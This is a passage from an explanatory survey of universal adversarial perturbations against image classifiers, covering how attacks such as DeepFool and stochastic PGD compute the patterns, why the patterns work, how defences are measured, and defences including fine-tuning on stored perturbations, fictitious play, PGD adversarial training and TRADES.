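# Defending image classifiers against universal adversarial perturbations

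## What universal perturbations are and how defences are measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units with weights learned from a large set of labelled pictures. A change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice can make these networks return a wrong label. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and the attacker usually computes a new one for each picture.

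A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern, the size of the image, that an attacker can add unchanged to any picture, causing most pictures to be misclassified. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such patterns exist for the leading networks of the time. They tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A single pattern that changed no pixel by more than 10 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale changed the predicted label of 77.8% of 50,000 validation images on the VGG-19 network and 93.7% on VGG-F. The rates for four other networks fell between these two.

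Some defences put a filter in front of the classifier. Others retrain the classifier, alter its weights or rebuild some of its internal layers. Published results are hard to compare because research groups use different attacks, limits on perturbation size and definitions of success.

### The definition

Let k(x) be the label that a classifier gives to image x, and let μ be the distribution from which the images come. A perturbation δ is universal if it meets two conditions:

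‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Pr[k(x + δ) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − τ, for x drawn from μ

The perturbation bound ε is the largest allowed value of the norm ‖δ‖. In most of this literature, the norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so ε = 10 means that no value changes by more than 10 out of 255. Some work instead uses the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole pattern. The tolerance τ is the largest fraction of images whose labels may stay the same, so with τ = 0.2 the pattern must change the label of at least 80% of images.

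An image-specific perturbation has to satisfy much less. It is the smallest pattern r(x) for which k(x + r(x)) differs from k(x), and the attacker solves that problem separately for every x. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, put the contrast in terms of the loss L, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label y:

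image-specific risk = average over x of [ max over ξ of L(x + ξ, y) ]

universal risk = max over δ of [ average over x of L(x + δ, y) ]

The image-specific and universal risks differ only in the order of maximising over perturbations and averaging over images. For the image-specific risk, the attacker picks the worst pattern after seeing each image, whereas for the universal risk the attacker picks the single pattern with the worst average effect across all images. Since an attacker who tailors patterns could choose the same one every time, the universal risk can never exceed the image-specific risk at the same bound. A network that resists every image-specific perturbation up to ε therefore resists every universal one up to ε, but the reverse does not hold.

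The extra constraint means the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, noted that universal attacks on ImageNet had used ε = 10, whereas image-specific perturbations of ε = 2 were often enough to degrade an ordinary network considerably.

### Why an attacker may prefer one pattern

The main advantage of a universal attack is that the attacker computes the pattern in advance and then only has to add it to each picture. An image-specific attack needs a separate optimisation run on each picture, which is awkward against a live video feed. The universal pattern can also be prepared from few pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 500 ImageNet images, fewer than one per class, and changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on the validation set. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues,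 2021) reports that a later method, built on singular vectors of the Jacobian (the matrix of a layer's sensitivities to each pixel), changed over 60% of labels using 64 images.

Universal perturbations also transfer: a pattern computed on one network often works on another whose weights the attacker has never seen. In the 2016 experiments, the VGG-19 pattern changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on five other networks at ε = 10, while the GoogLeNet pattern changed 39.2% to 46.2%. *BackWeak* (2025) still lists transfer across architectures and training strategies as a characteristic property of these patterns. Transfer mostly fails, however, when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, made a pattern on VGG-16 that caused that network to classify 82.9%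 of images as "sea lion". The same pattern produced that label for 13.7% of images on the closely related VGG-19, and for 0.03% or less on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

Some physical attacks have to be universal. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) placed a mostly translucent sticker over a camera lens. The sticker cannot change with the scene, so it adds the same pattern to every frame. The attack made a classifier mistake objects of a certain type for a class chosen in advance, which is a narrower effect than fooling it on all images. They also had to restrict the pattern to what a sticker can physically produce. Mummadi and colleagues cite this attack as a reason to take universal perturbations seriously. They also cite earlier digital experiments in which a universal pattern hid nearby pedestrians from a network that labels every pixel of a street scene,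 an error that could deceive an emergency braking system.

### How attackers compute the pattern

Tests of defences rely mainly on two procedures. The older one is the iterative DeepFool method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. It uses the decision boundary, which is the surface in the space of all possible images where two labels tie. DeepFool itself attacks one image at a time. It treats the boundary near the image as flat, steps towards the nearest part of it, and repeats until the label changes. The universal version works as follows.

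1. Start with δ = 0 and a set of training images (10,000 in the main ImageNet experiment).
2. Take the next image x and add the current δ. If the label has already changed, move on.
3. If it has not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra pattern that carries x + δ across the boundary, and add that pattern to δ.
4. Project δ back to the bound. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means trimming every pixel change to the range from −ε to ε.
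5. Pass through the set again until δ changes the labels of the desired share of images.

Shuffling the images yields a different pattern each time, so a network has many universal perturbations, and blocking one does not block the rest. The method is slow because it processes images one at a time and runs an inner optimisation for each. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that it is not guaranteed to converge.

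The newer procedure raises the mean loss directly. It adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard image-specific attack. PGD starts from a random pattern within the bound and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves every pixel a fixed step α according to the gradient's sign, clips the result to the bound and repeats:

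ξ ← clip[ξ + α · sign(∇L(x + ξ, y))]

The attacker obtains a universal perturbation by replacing the loss on one image with the mean loss over many. Computing that mean over thousands of images at every step takes a lot of computation, so the attacker draws a small random batch each time. This is stochastic gradient ascent, or stochastic PGD when the steps use only the sign of the gradient. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen class and minimises the loss.

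Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, so a pattern can achieve a high mean loss by producing an enormous loss on a few images while the rest are still classified correctly. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss that any one image can contribute. Mummadi and colleagues also cap it, so that the attack gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct class below 0.2.

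In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues compared gradient ascent with iterative DeepFool on ImageNet at ε = 10, giving each the same 5,000 training images and ten passes. On InceptionV1, gradient ascent cut validation accuracy from 69.7% to 19.8% in 482 seconds, while iterative DeepFool cut it to 40.7% in 9,856 seconds. On VGG-16, gradient ascent cut accuracy to 22.5% in 953 seconds, and iterative DeepFool cut it to 36.0% in 6,076 seconds. More passes might have narrowed the gap in strength, but would have taken even longer. Testing a defence only against iterative DeepFool is therefore probably a weak test.

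Four other attacks appear often in papers on defences. DF-UAP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, treats the perturbation like network weights and trains it with the Adam optimiser on batches of images. GAP (generative adversarial perturbations) trains a separate generator network that turns a random pattern into a perturbation and scales it to the bound. SGA (stochastic gradient aggregation) pools the gradients of several small batches into each update. LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise) confines the change to a small visible patch but does not limit how much the pixels inside it may change. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) divides universal attacks into noise-based ones, which optimise the pattern itself, and generator-based ones. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses evolutionary search,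 which few earlier universal attacks had tried.

### Why one pattern works on many images

It is not obvious that universal perturbations should exist. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal perturbation with random noise of the same ℓ2 length, 2,000, on the network CaffeNet. The perturbation changed about 85% of labels and the noise changed 10%. They estimated that random noise would need a length of around 20,000 to change the label of a typical image. If the decision boundaries near different images ran in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would need about that length too. Theirs works at a tenth of that length, so the directions of the boundaries must be related.

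To find out what, they computed the smallest image-specific perturbation for each of many images. That perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it points along the boundary's normal. They scaled the normals to equal length, stacked them into a matrix and examined its singular values, which measure how strongly the normals are concentrated along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The values fell off quickly, while those for a matrix of random directions fell slowly. Most normals therefore lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and a pattern within that subspace pushes many images towards their boundaries at once. A random pattern from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors changed nearly 38% of labels on fresh images. This is well above 10% but well below 85%, which suggests that correlated normals are part of the explanation.

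A year later, the same group proved theorems about universal perturbations in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017). They first assumed that decision boundaries are flat near each image, and set the length of the smallest image-specific perturbation to 1. If the normals to the boundaries lie near a subspace of m dimensions, then there is a single perturbation, with length on the order of √m, that changes the label of most images when either added or subtracted. Random noise needs a length on the order of √d, where d is the number of pixel values, so a small m makes the classifier vulnerable. For a linear classifier with L classes, m is L − 1. For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the theorem guarantees only universal perturbations much larger than those attackers find, so the flat model leaves most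 of the vulnerability unexplained.

Their stronger result concerns curvature. Where a boundary is positively curved along some direction, it bends towards the image, so a step in that direction crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary. Suppose there is a subspace of m dimensions in which, for almost every image, the boundary curves by at least κ along most directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that a universal perturbation then exists with length of roughly κ⁻¹/√m + κ⁻¹ᐟ², so greater shared curvature allows a smaller perturbation. The theorem also predicts that random vectors from such a subspace will act as universal perturbations. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) confirmed that the positively curved directions are largely common to different images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that curved boundaries are not easier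 to attack in general, because vulnerability depends on the distance to the boundary. Researchers have observed the link between curved and vulnerable directions in neural networks, but it need not hold for every classifier.

Zhang and colleagues studied the question by comparing logits, the raw scores a classifier computes for each class before it assigns a label. They fed VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and measured how strongly the logits of the sum correlated with those of each part. They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph's logits were the ones that correlated more strongly with the sum's.

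When a universal "sea lion" pattern was added to an image, the logits of the sum followed those of the pattern and had almost no correlation with those of the image. With random noise, the image dominated instead. The image also dominated with image-specific perturbations, whose logits when fed in alone correlated only weakly with those of the sum, although the label still changed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that, contrary to the usual view, the universal perturbation acts as the dominant feature and the image acts like noise added to it. The effect was weaker for untargeted universal patterns.

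If the images are only background, an attacker should not need the classifier's own training data. Tests supported this prediction, as patterns made from three unrelated photograph collections worked almost as well on ImageNet classifiers as patterns made from ImageNet itself. However, plain white images and random noise worked less well as background, so the photographs are not purely noise and contribute some structure that the optimisation needs.

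According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), the patches of a universal perturbation that look most like the target class to a person are also the most effective, while image-specific perturbations contain no such recognisable regions. Mummadi and colleagues' explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can erase what is in the picture, for instance by weakening the edges of a windowsill, while a universal one can only add structure because its maker doesn't know where the edges will be. They also found that an undefended ImageNet model assigned nearly all perturbed images to the same wrong class, even though the attack had no target.

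The geometric account and the feature account are compatible, since a direction in which boundaries lie close to many images may well encode a class. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* argues that the directions a network uses for correct prediction overlap with those in which it is vulnerable. If the overlap is unavoidable, every gain in robustness reduces clean accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues replied that the evidence came from undefended models and called for the analysis to be repeated on a defended one.

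### The measures, with an example

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the same share after the attacker has added the perturbation. The definition of attack success rate depends on the attacker's aim. For a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen class, it is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the chosen class. For an untargeted attack, which aims at any wrong class, it is the share of images whose predicted label changes, which many papers call the fooling ratio.

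If 100 of 1,000 test images belong to the target class, and the perturbation makes the classifier assign 720 of the other 900 to that class, the targeted attack success rate is 720/900 = 80%. The two remaining measures require more detailed counts, and the figures below are invented for illustration.

| Images | Number | Correct under attack | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other classes, newly sent to the target | 710 | no | yes |
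| Other classes, already mistaken for the target before the attack | 10 | no | no |
| Other classes, correct before and after | 120 | yes | no |
| Other classes, same wrong label before and after | 40 | no | no |
| Other classes, moved to some third class | 20 | no | yes |
| Target class, correct before and after | 80 | yes | no |
| Target class, wrong before and correct after | 15 | yes | yes |
| Target class, same wrong label before and after | 5 | no | no |

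Accuracy under attack is (120 + 80 + 15)/1,000 = 21.5%, and the untargeted rate is (710 + 20 + 15)/1,000 = 74.5%. The same perturbation on the same model therefore has a success rate of 80% by the targeted measure and 74.5% by the untargeted one, while the model misclassifies 78.5% of the images.

The results differ because each measure counts different images. The targeted rate excludes images of the target class and does not count errors that land in other classes. The untargeted rate leaves out images that were wrong all along, and it counts the 15 images that the perturbation corrected as successes for the attacker. Shafahi and colleagues reported accuracy instead of the fooling ratio to avoid counting such corrections as successes. The targeted fooling ratio of Zhang and colleagues is the share of all images, including those of the target class, that are labelled as the target. Here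 it would be 815/1,000 = 81.5%. Including the target class hardly matters with 1,000 equally sized classes, but with ten, even a harmless perturbation would score about 10%.

The measures can disagree much more once the model is defended. Suppose a defence reduces the number of images classified as the target from 720 to 90, out of 900 images outside the target class, so the targeted success rate drops from 80% to 10%. Of the other 810 images, 270 are classified correctly and 540 are assigned to various wrong classes. If 80 of the 100 target-class images are also classified correctly, accuracy under attack is 35%. The defence has largely stopped the attacker from choosing the error, but the classifier is still close to useless. A paper that reported only the targeted rate would make the defence look successful.

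All of these figures hold for one bound. Universal robustness, written ε_uni(75%), is instead the smallest bound at which the evaluation finds a universal perturbation that causes 75% misclassification, so a larger value is better. Mummadi and colleagues estimate it with ten rounds of binary search between 0 and 255. In each round they run stochastic PGD at one bound, then move to a smaller bound if the attack reaches 75% or a larger one if it fails. In their 2018 tests, an undefended ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had a clean accuracy of 93.25% and a universal robustness of 14.9. For an undefended wide residual network on 200 ImageNet classes, the figures were 77.57% and 8.4.

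The 75% includes images that the model would get wrong anyway. The ImageNet network above starts with 22% errors, so the perturbation has to add about 53 percentage points, compared with about 68 for the CIFAR-10 network. A defence that lowers clean accuracy therefore leaves the attacker fewer errors to add. The estimate is an upper bound on the true robustness, since a better attack might have reached 75% with a smaller pattern.

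A few defences also rely on a measurement inside the network, such as layer-wise entropy, which describes how evenly activation is spread across a layer's neurons. Entropy is low when a few neurons account for most of the activation.

### The threat model and the harder test

A threat model specifies what the attacker can know and do. The usual one for universal perturbations is white-box. In the version Mummadi and colleagues describe, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can see the outputs and loss gradients for any input. The attacker may alter every pixel but tries to keep the largest change to any pixel small. The attacker does not know which images the perturbation will be added to, and has only other images from the same distribution to work with.

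A white-box attacker may have access to either the original network or the defended one. In an attack on the undefended model, the evaluator computes δ on the original network and then tests it on the defended network. In an attack on the defended model, the evaluator computes a new δ with full access to the defended network. Only the second attack tests whether universal perturbations still exist for the network that people would use.

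The transfer results from 2016 show how much the easier test can overstate a defence's strength. The pattern computed for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of that network's labels, while the one computed for VGG-19 changed only 53.6% of them. This 25-point drop occurred without any defence, because the second pattern had been fitted to other weights. Any defence that changes the weights can appear stronger because of the same mismatch. Defences that filter the input raise a similar doubt. Shafahi and colleagues recall that attackers who knew about such a filter had easily bypassed it, at least with image-specific perturbations. In their 2021 survey, Zhang and colleagues knew of only one kind of defence that strong white-box attacks had not broken, adversarial training. It trains the network on perturbed images with their correct labels, recomputing the perturbations to maximise the loss as the network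 learns to minimise it.

The strength of a fresh attack still depends on its settings. Shafahi and colleagues attacked one undefended CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8 with several versions of gradient ascent. The network's accuracy was 42.56% under plain gradient steps and 13.79% under steps that used only the sign of the gradient.

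## Fine-tuning on stored perturbations

The most direct defence against universal perturbations is to include them in the training data. The defender computes some for the trained network, adds them to training images without changing the labels, and trains the network a little longer, which is called fine-tuning. The attacker can then compute a new perturbation for the fine-tuned network, so the defender may have to repeat the process.

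### The original defence

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in the 2016 paper that introduced universal perturbations. They used VGG-F, the network on which their attack had changed the most labels, with ImageNet images and ε = 10. Each round went as follows.

1. Compute a pool of ten universal perturbations for the current network with iterative DeepFool.
2. Go through the training images. With probability 0.5 leave an image as it is, and otherwise add a pattern drawn at random from the pool.
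3. Train the network on these images for five epochs, meaning five passes through the training set.
4. Compute a new universal perturbation for the fine-tuned network and measure its fooling ratio on the validation images.

In step 2 they scaled down the pattern δ for each image x. They used x + αδ, where α is the smallest multiplier that changes the network's label for x, so each perturbed training image lay just across the decision boundary. They found that this caused less overfitting than adding the same pattern to every image. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on new ones.

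Before fine-tuning, the attack's fooling ratio, the share of labels it changed, was 93.7%. After one round, a freshly computed perturbation had a fooling ratio of 76.2%. A second round, with ten new perturbations computed for the fine-tuned network and five more epochs of training, raised the ratio to 80.0%. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. Fine-tuning also slightly raised the error rate on unaltered images, which the researchers suggested might be due to overfitting to the perturbed images.

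Each of the three figures comes from attacking the network as it stood at that point, so the two later ones measure attacks on the defended model, which is a harder test. However, the attack was iterative DeepFool, and gradient ascent might have changed more labels. The rise from 76.2% to 80.0% may be partly chance, since the paper gives only one figure for each round. Even when the defence was at its best, a single faint pattern changed about three in four of the network's labels. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) later tested fine-tuning on known perturbations again, and the section on low-entropy samples covers that test.

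### A generator in place of the pool

Ten patterns are a small sample, and more variety might have helped. Like GAP, *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) trains a generator network, which turns 100 random numbers into a universal perturbation. The generator's loss falls as the classifier becomes less confident in its original label and more confident in the most likely alternative, and a further term penalises large patterns. Each new set of random numbers gives a different pattern.

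The patterns differed, though not by much. Hayes and Danezis compared pairs of them with a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. The score stayed at or below 0.8 throughout training, while the pixel-by-pixel difference between the patterns kept growing. Varying the random numbers did not weaken the attack. For a VGG-19 classifier on CIFAR-10, with a bound equivalent to ε = 10, the error rate was 66.6% with varied numbers and 66.1% with fixed ones.

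An earlier conference submission had reported that training on universal perturbations virtually eliminated their effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Hayes and Danezis reasoned that if such training was a real defence, repeated attack and retraining should drive the error on perturbed images towards zero. They tested this by training a generator against VGG-19, retraining VGG-19 on images perturbed by that generator, then training a new generator against the retrained model, and so on for 20 rounds.

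After each retraining, the classifier correctly labelled nearly all images that carried the current generator's patterns, which confirmed the earlier report. But each new generator fooled it again. Attack success fell by 25% between the first round and the last, after which neither the classifier nor the generator improved. If the first attack reached the 66.6% error rate given above, the last reached about 50%, or about 42% if the 25% means percentage points.

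### Why training on known patterns gives little protection

Mummadi and colleagues' 2018 explanation is that the network probably overfits to a fixed distribution of perturbations, because the perturbations do not change while the network's weights do. After training, the attacker uses the final weights to compute a new perturbation, which the network was not trained on.

The results of Hayes and Danezis are the clearest evidence that fine-tuning can overfit to the stored perturbations. The same classifier was almost immune to the perturbations it had trained on but still vulnerable to new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also adjusted the pattern strength in the original defence after seeing more overfitting without the adjustment.

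Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet from different shufflings of the same images. The cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Suppose fine-tuning gives a network a linear detector for one stored pattern, and later layers use its output to cancel that pattern. The detector's response to a new pattern of equal length is proportional to the cosine between the two patterns, so at a cosine of 0.1 or less it is at most a tenth as strong. Ten detectors for ten perpendicular stored patterns would together capture at most 10 × 0.1² = 10% of the new pattern's squared length. Real networks are not linear, but this calculation suggests how a network could cancel every stored pattern and remain vulnerable to most others.

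Storing more perturbations may not solve the problem, because fine-tuning moves the decision boundaries and may make the classifier vulnerable in new directions as it removes old vulnerabilities. If the low-dimensional subspace that contains most boundary normals stayed fixed during fine-tuning, enough stored perturbations would eventually cover it.

The experiments above cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In both, the defender replaced the old perturbations with new ones in every round, so the network may have lost its resistance to the old ones. A fairer test of the explanation would keep all the old perturbations and continue to add new ones.

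### Fictitious play

Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built such a defence. They treat attack and defence as a game between two players. The classifier player picks a network f to make the loss small, and the attacker, whom they call the conman, picks a universal perturbation δ to make the same loss large. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss:

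min over f of [ max over δ of L(f, D + δ) ]

Here D is the training set, D + δ is the same set with δ added to every image, and L is the mean loss.

Repeatedly fine-tuning a classifier on the newest perturbations resembles a game in which each player answers the opponent's latest move. If two people play rock-paper-scissors this way, both starting with rock, they will both play paper next, then scissors, then rock again, and never settle. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) showed that adversarial training may fail to converge for the same reason, even in a simple model where a robust classifier exists at the Nash equilibrium, the point where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This result may help explain why the earlier defences stalled, although it does not deal with universal perturbations in particular.

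Fictitious play, a method from 1951, has each player answer the opponent's whole history instead. In rock-paper-scissors, the frequencies of the three moves then approach one third each. For classifiers, the two moves in round n are:

δₙ = the δ that maximises (1/n) · [ L(f₀, D + δ) + … + L(fₙ₋₁, D + δ) ]

fₙ = the f that minimises (1/n) · [ L(f, D + δ₀) + … + L(f, D + δₙ₋₁) ]

with δ₀ = 0, so the unaltered images always remain in the training data. The attacker looks for one pattern that works on average against all past networks, and the defender for one network that works on average against all past patterns. At the end, the defender classifies each image with a network drawn at random from the whole collection.

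A stored perturbation takes no more memory than an image, but keeping every past network soon becomes impractical. Pérolat and colleagues therefore trained a single network to stand in for all the past ones, by minimising the average of the losses that each of them had minimised. One round of their algorithm works as follows.

1. Take the unaltered training set and every perturbation in the store.
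2. Train the current network on all of them, for 10,000 steps of gradient descent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 or 5,000 on ImageNet, with 256 images per step.
3. Freeze the network and compute one new universal perturbation against it by projected gradient ascent. This takes 20,000 steps on the CIFAR datasets or 10,000 on ImageNet, with 100 images per step.
4. Measure accuracy on images that carry the new perturbation.
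5. Add the perturbation to the store and return to step 1.

On CIFAR-10, each round processes 2.56 million images in training and 2 million in the attack, so the attack adds roughly 80% to the number of images processed. The published algorithm computes one new universal perturbation per round, although Shafahi and colleagues later described it as computing one after every gradient step, which would require thousands of times more computation.

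### Results of fictitious play

Pérolat and colleagues compared fictitious play with ordinary training and with standard adversarial training, which computes a separate perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10, with a network modelled on VGG and a perturbation bound of 16, fictitious play gave the highest accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy was slightly below that of ordinary training and above that of adversarial training. Standard adversarial training gave no protection in this test, which they attributed to the bound being much larger than is usual for that method.

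The CIFAR-100 experiments used the same architecture and a lower perturbation bound of 8, which was still enough to defeat the ordinary network. The network trained with fictitious play was almost as accurate under attack as on unaltered images. A ResNet-50 was also trained on ImageNet with a bound of 24 to show that the method scales to a large dataset.

Two further experiments replaced the faint pattern with a visible patch at a random position in the image. The patch's diameter was 0.4 times the image size on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 times on ImageNet. Fictitious play again gave higher accuracy under attack than ordinary training, but slightly lower accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images.

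The evaluation always used the newest perturbation, computed against the current network before it had trained on that perturbation, so the attack targeted the defended model. The same attack, with the same settings, also generated the training perturbations, so the tests do not measure the network's robustness to other attacks. The attack used cross-entropy without a cap, which may have made it weaker.

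### Does a growing store prevent overfitting?

The CIFAR-100 result fits the overfitting explanation well. If networks fail because they train on a fixed set of perturbations, adding to that set during training should help, and it did. But the explanation cannot apply to fictitious play in its original form. Mummadi and colleagues included fictitious play among the methods that overfit to perturbations that do not change during training, yet its set of stored perturbations changes in every round.

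What stays fixed is the store within a round. The network takes 5,000 or 10,000 training steps between one new pattern and the next, and its weak directions can shift throughout. The store also responds more slowly as it grows, because each new pattern joins a longer list. The averaging that Pérolat and colleagues use to replace the collection of networks makes this worse. An old perturbation appears in the losses of many past networks and the newest appears in only one. Working through their formula gives these shares of the training loss:

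| Round | Unaltered images | Oldest perturbation | Newest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% (the same one) |
| 5 | 54.7% | 21.4% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 35.7% | 17.5% | 0.9% |
| 45 | 11.7% | 7.4% | 0.05% |

By round 45, the oldest perturbation, computed for an earlier version of the network, counts about 150 times as much as the newest, which exposes the current network's weakness. Drawing evenly from the store would raise the newest perturbation's share to only 1/45, or about 2%. Fictitious play therefore protects against forgetting but adapts slowly to new attacks.

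The theory behind the method does not guarantee more. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks* (2018), which applies fictitious play to a different problem, notes that the convergence result covers zero-sum games with a finite number of strategies, but pixel changes and network weights vary continuously. The result also concerns each player's whole history of moves, whereas Pérolat and colleagues train one network on an average.

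Mummadi and colleagues reran the method on CIFAR-10 for 45 epochs, adding one DeepFool perturbation per epoch and drawing evenly from all those collected so far. Both this version and the original fine-tuning defence produced less robust and less accurate classifiers than the group's own batch-shared training, and required more computation. All three defences used the same ResNet20, so the network could have become more robust than it did with stored perturbations. Slow adaptation is therefore a more likely cause of the weaker robustness than a lack of capacity. This evidence is indirect because none of these papers varied only how often new perturbations were added.

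Pérolat and colleagues ruled out recomputing the perturbation for every batch of training images, which would keep it current as the weights change. They considered this infeasible because a universal perturbation takes several orders of magnitude longer to compute than an image-specific one.

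## Adversarial training with a separate perturbation for each image

Recomputing a universal perturbation for every batch of training images is too slow, but computing a perturbation for a single image takes only a few gradient steps. Standard adversarial training therefore perturbs each image separately, with a new perturbation each time the image is used. This training also protects against universal perturbations, although it does not target them.

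### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of this training in one formula:

min over θ of [ average over (x, y) of [ max over ξ of L(θ, x + ξ, y) ] ]

Here θ is the network's weights, and ξ is any pattern within the bound ε. The inner maximization attacks a single image, and the outer minimization trains the network. If the whole expression is close to zero, no allowed pattern fools the network on more than a few images.

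For CIFAR-10 they set ε = 8. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. For each image, compute a perturbation with seven PGD steps of size 2.
3. Add each pattern to its image and compute the mean loss against the correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

Training computes the perturbations for each new batch using the updated weights, so they never become outdated as stored perturbations do. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so a training step takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one.

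Step 4 does not obviously lower the objective, since the new weights may have a different worst pattern. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient of the loss at the worst pattern gives a direction in which the maximum loss falls. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD only approximates the worst pattern. In the experiments, however, the loss on perturbed images fell steadily.

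The method also depends on PGD finding patterns that are nearly the worst possible. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The resulting patterns lay far apart, but their losses were almost equal, with no outliers. A much worse pattern could still exist, though gradient methods would probably not find it. Training against a weaker, one-step attack failed when the perturbation bound was large. The network overfitted to the narrow range of patterns the attack produced, and PGD still fooled it.

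Robust classification also needs a larger network. Small networks that could learn to classify unaltered images gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. In 2017, a wide ResNet reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. A 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8 cut the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 45.8%. By 2024, the most robust CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) had an accuracy of 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same bound. AutoAttack, a set of four image-specific attacks, has become the standard test.

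### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided the errors under attack into two groups. Some images are misclassified even without a perturbation. Others are classified correctly but lie within ε of a decision boundary, so a perturbation can carry them across. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each group:

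min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ξ of L(f(x), f(x + ξ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for image x. The first term compares the prediction on the unaltered image with the correct label. The second compares the predictions with and without the perturbation, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image. For this comparison, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The second term doesn't involve the label, so it can also be used to train on unlabelled images.

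The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the defender gives up for robustness. (The TRADES paper writes it as 1/λ.) In 2019 Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked each defended model with 20-step PGD at a bound of about 8:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

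Increasing the value from 0.1 to 1 raised accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack by another 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the full increase from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, so the loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the task.

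A small example from the same paper shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable. Suppose the "images" are points on a line, and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can always fool it because every point lies within ε of a boundary. A universal attacker does just as well against this classifier, because shifting all the points by ε changes the label it gives to nearly every one. A classifier that always returns the same label is wrong half the time, but no attacker can increase its error rate.

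In 2019, TRADES looked considerably better than the original PGD training. A wide network trained with TRADES at β = 6 kept 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, though its clean accuracy was lower (84.92% against 87.30%). Later comparisons show a smaller advantage. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method. TRADES reached 47.62% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD training reached 46.74%, with clean accuracies of 79.67% and 82.92%. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) cites a 2020 finding that PGD training achieves a comparable trade-off if the defender adjusts the training bound. The section on low-entropy samples describes a test of TRADES against universal perturbations.

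### Why this protects against universal perturbations

PGD training minimises the image-specific risk defined in the first section, which Mummadi and colleagues call the adversarial risk. They compare it and the universal risk with a third quantity, the mean loss on unaltered images:

expected risk = average over x of L(x, y)

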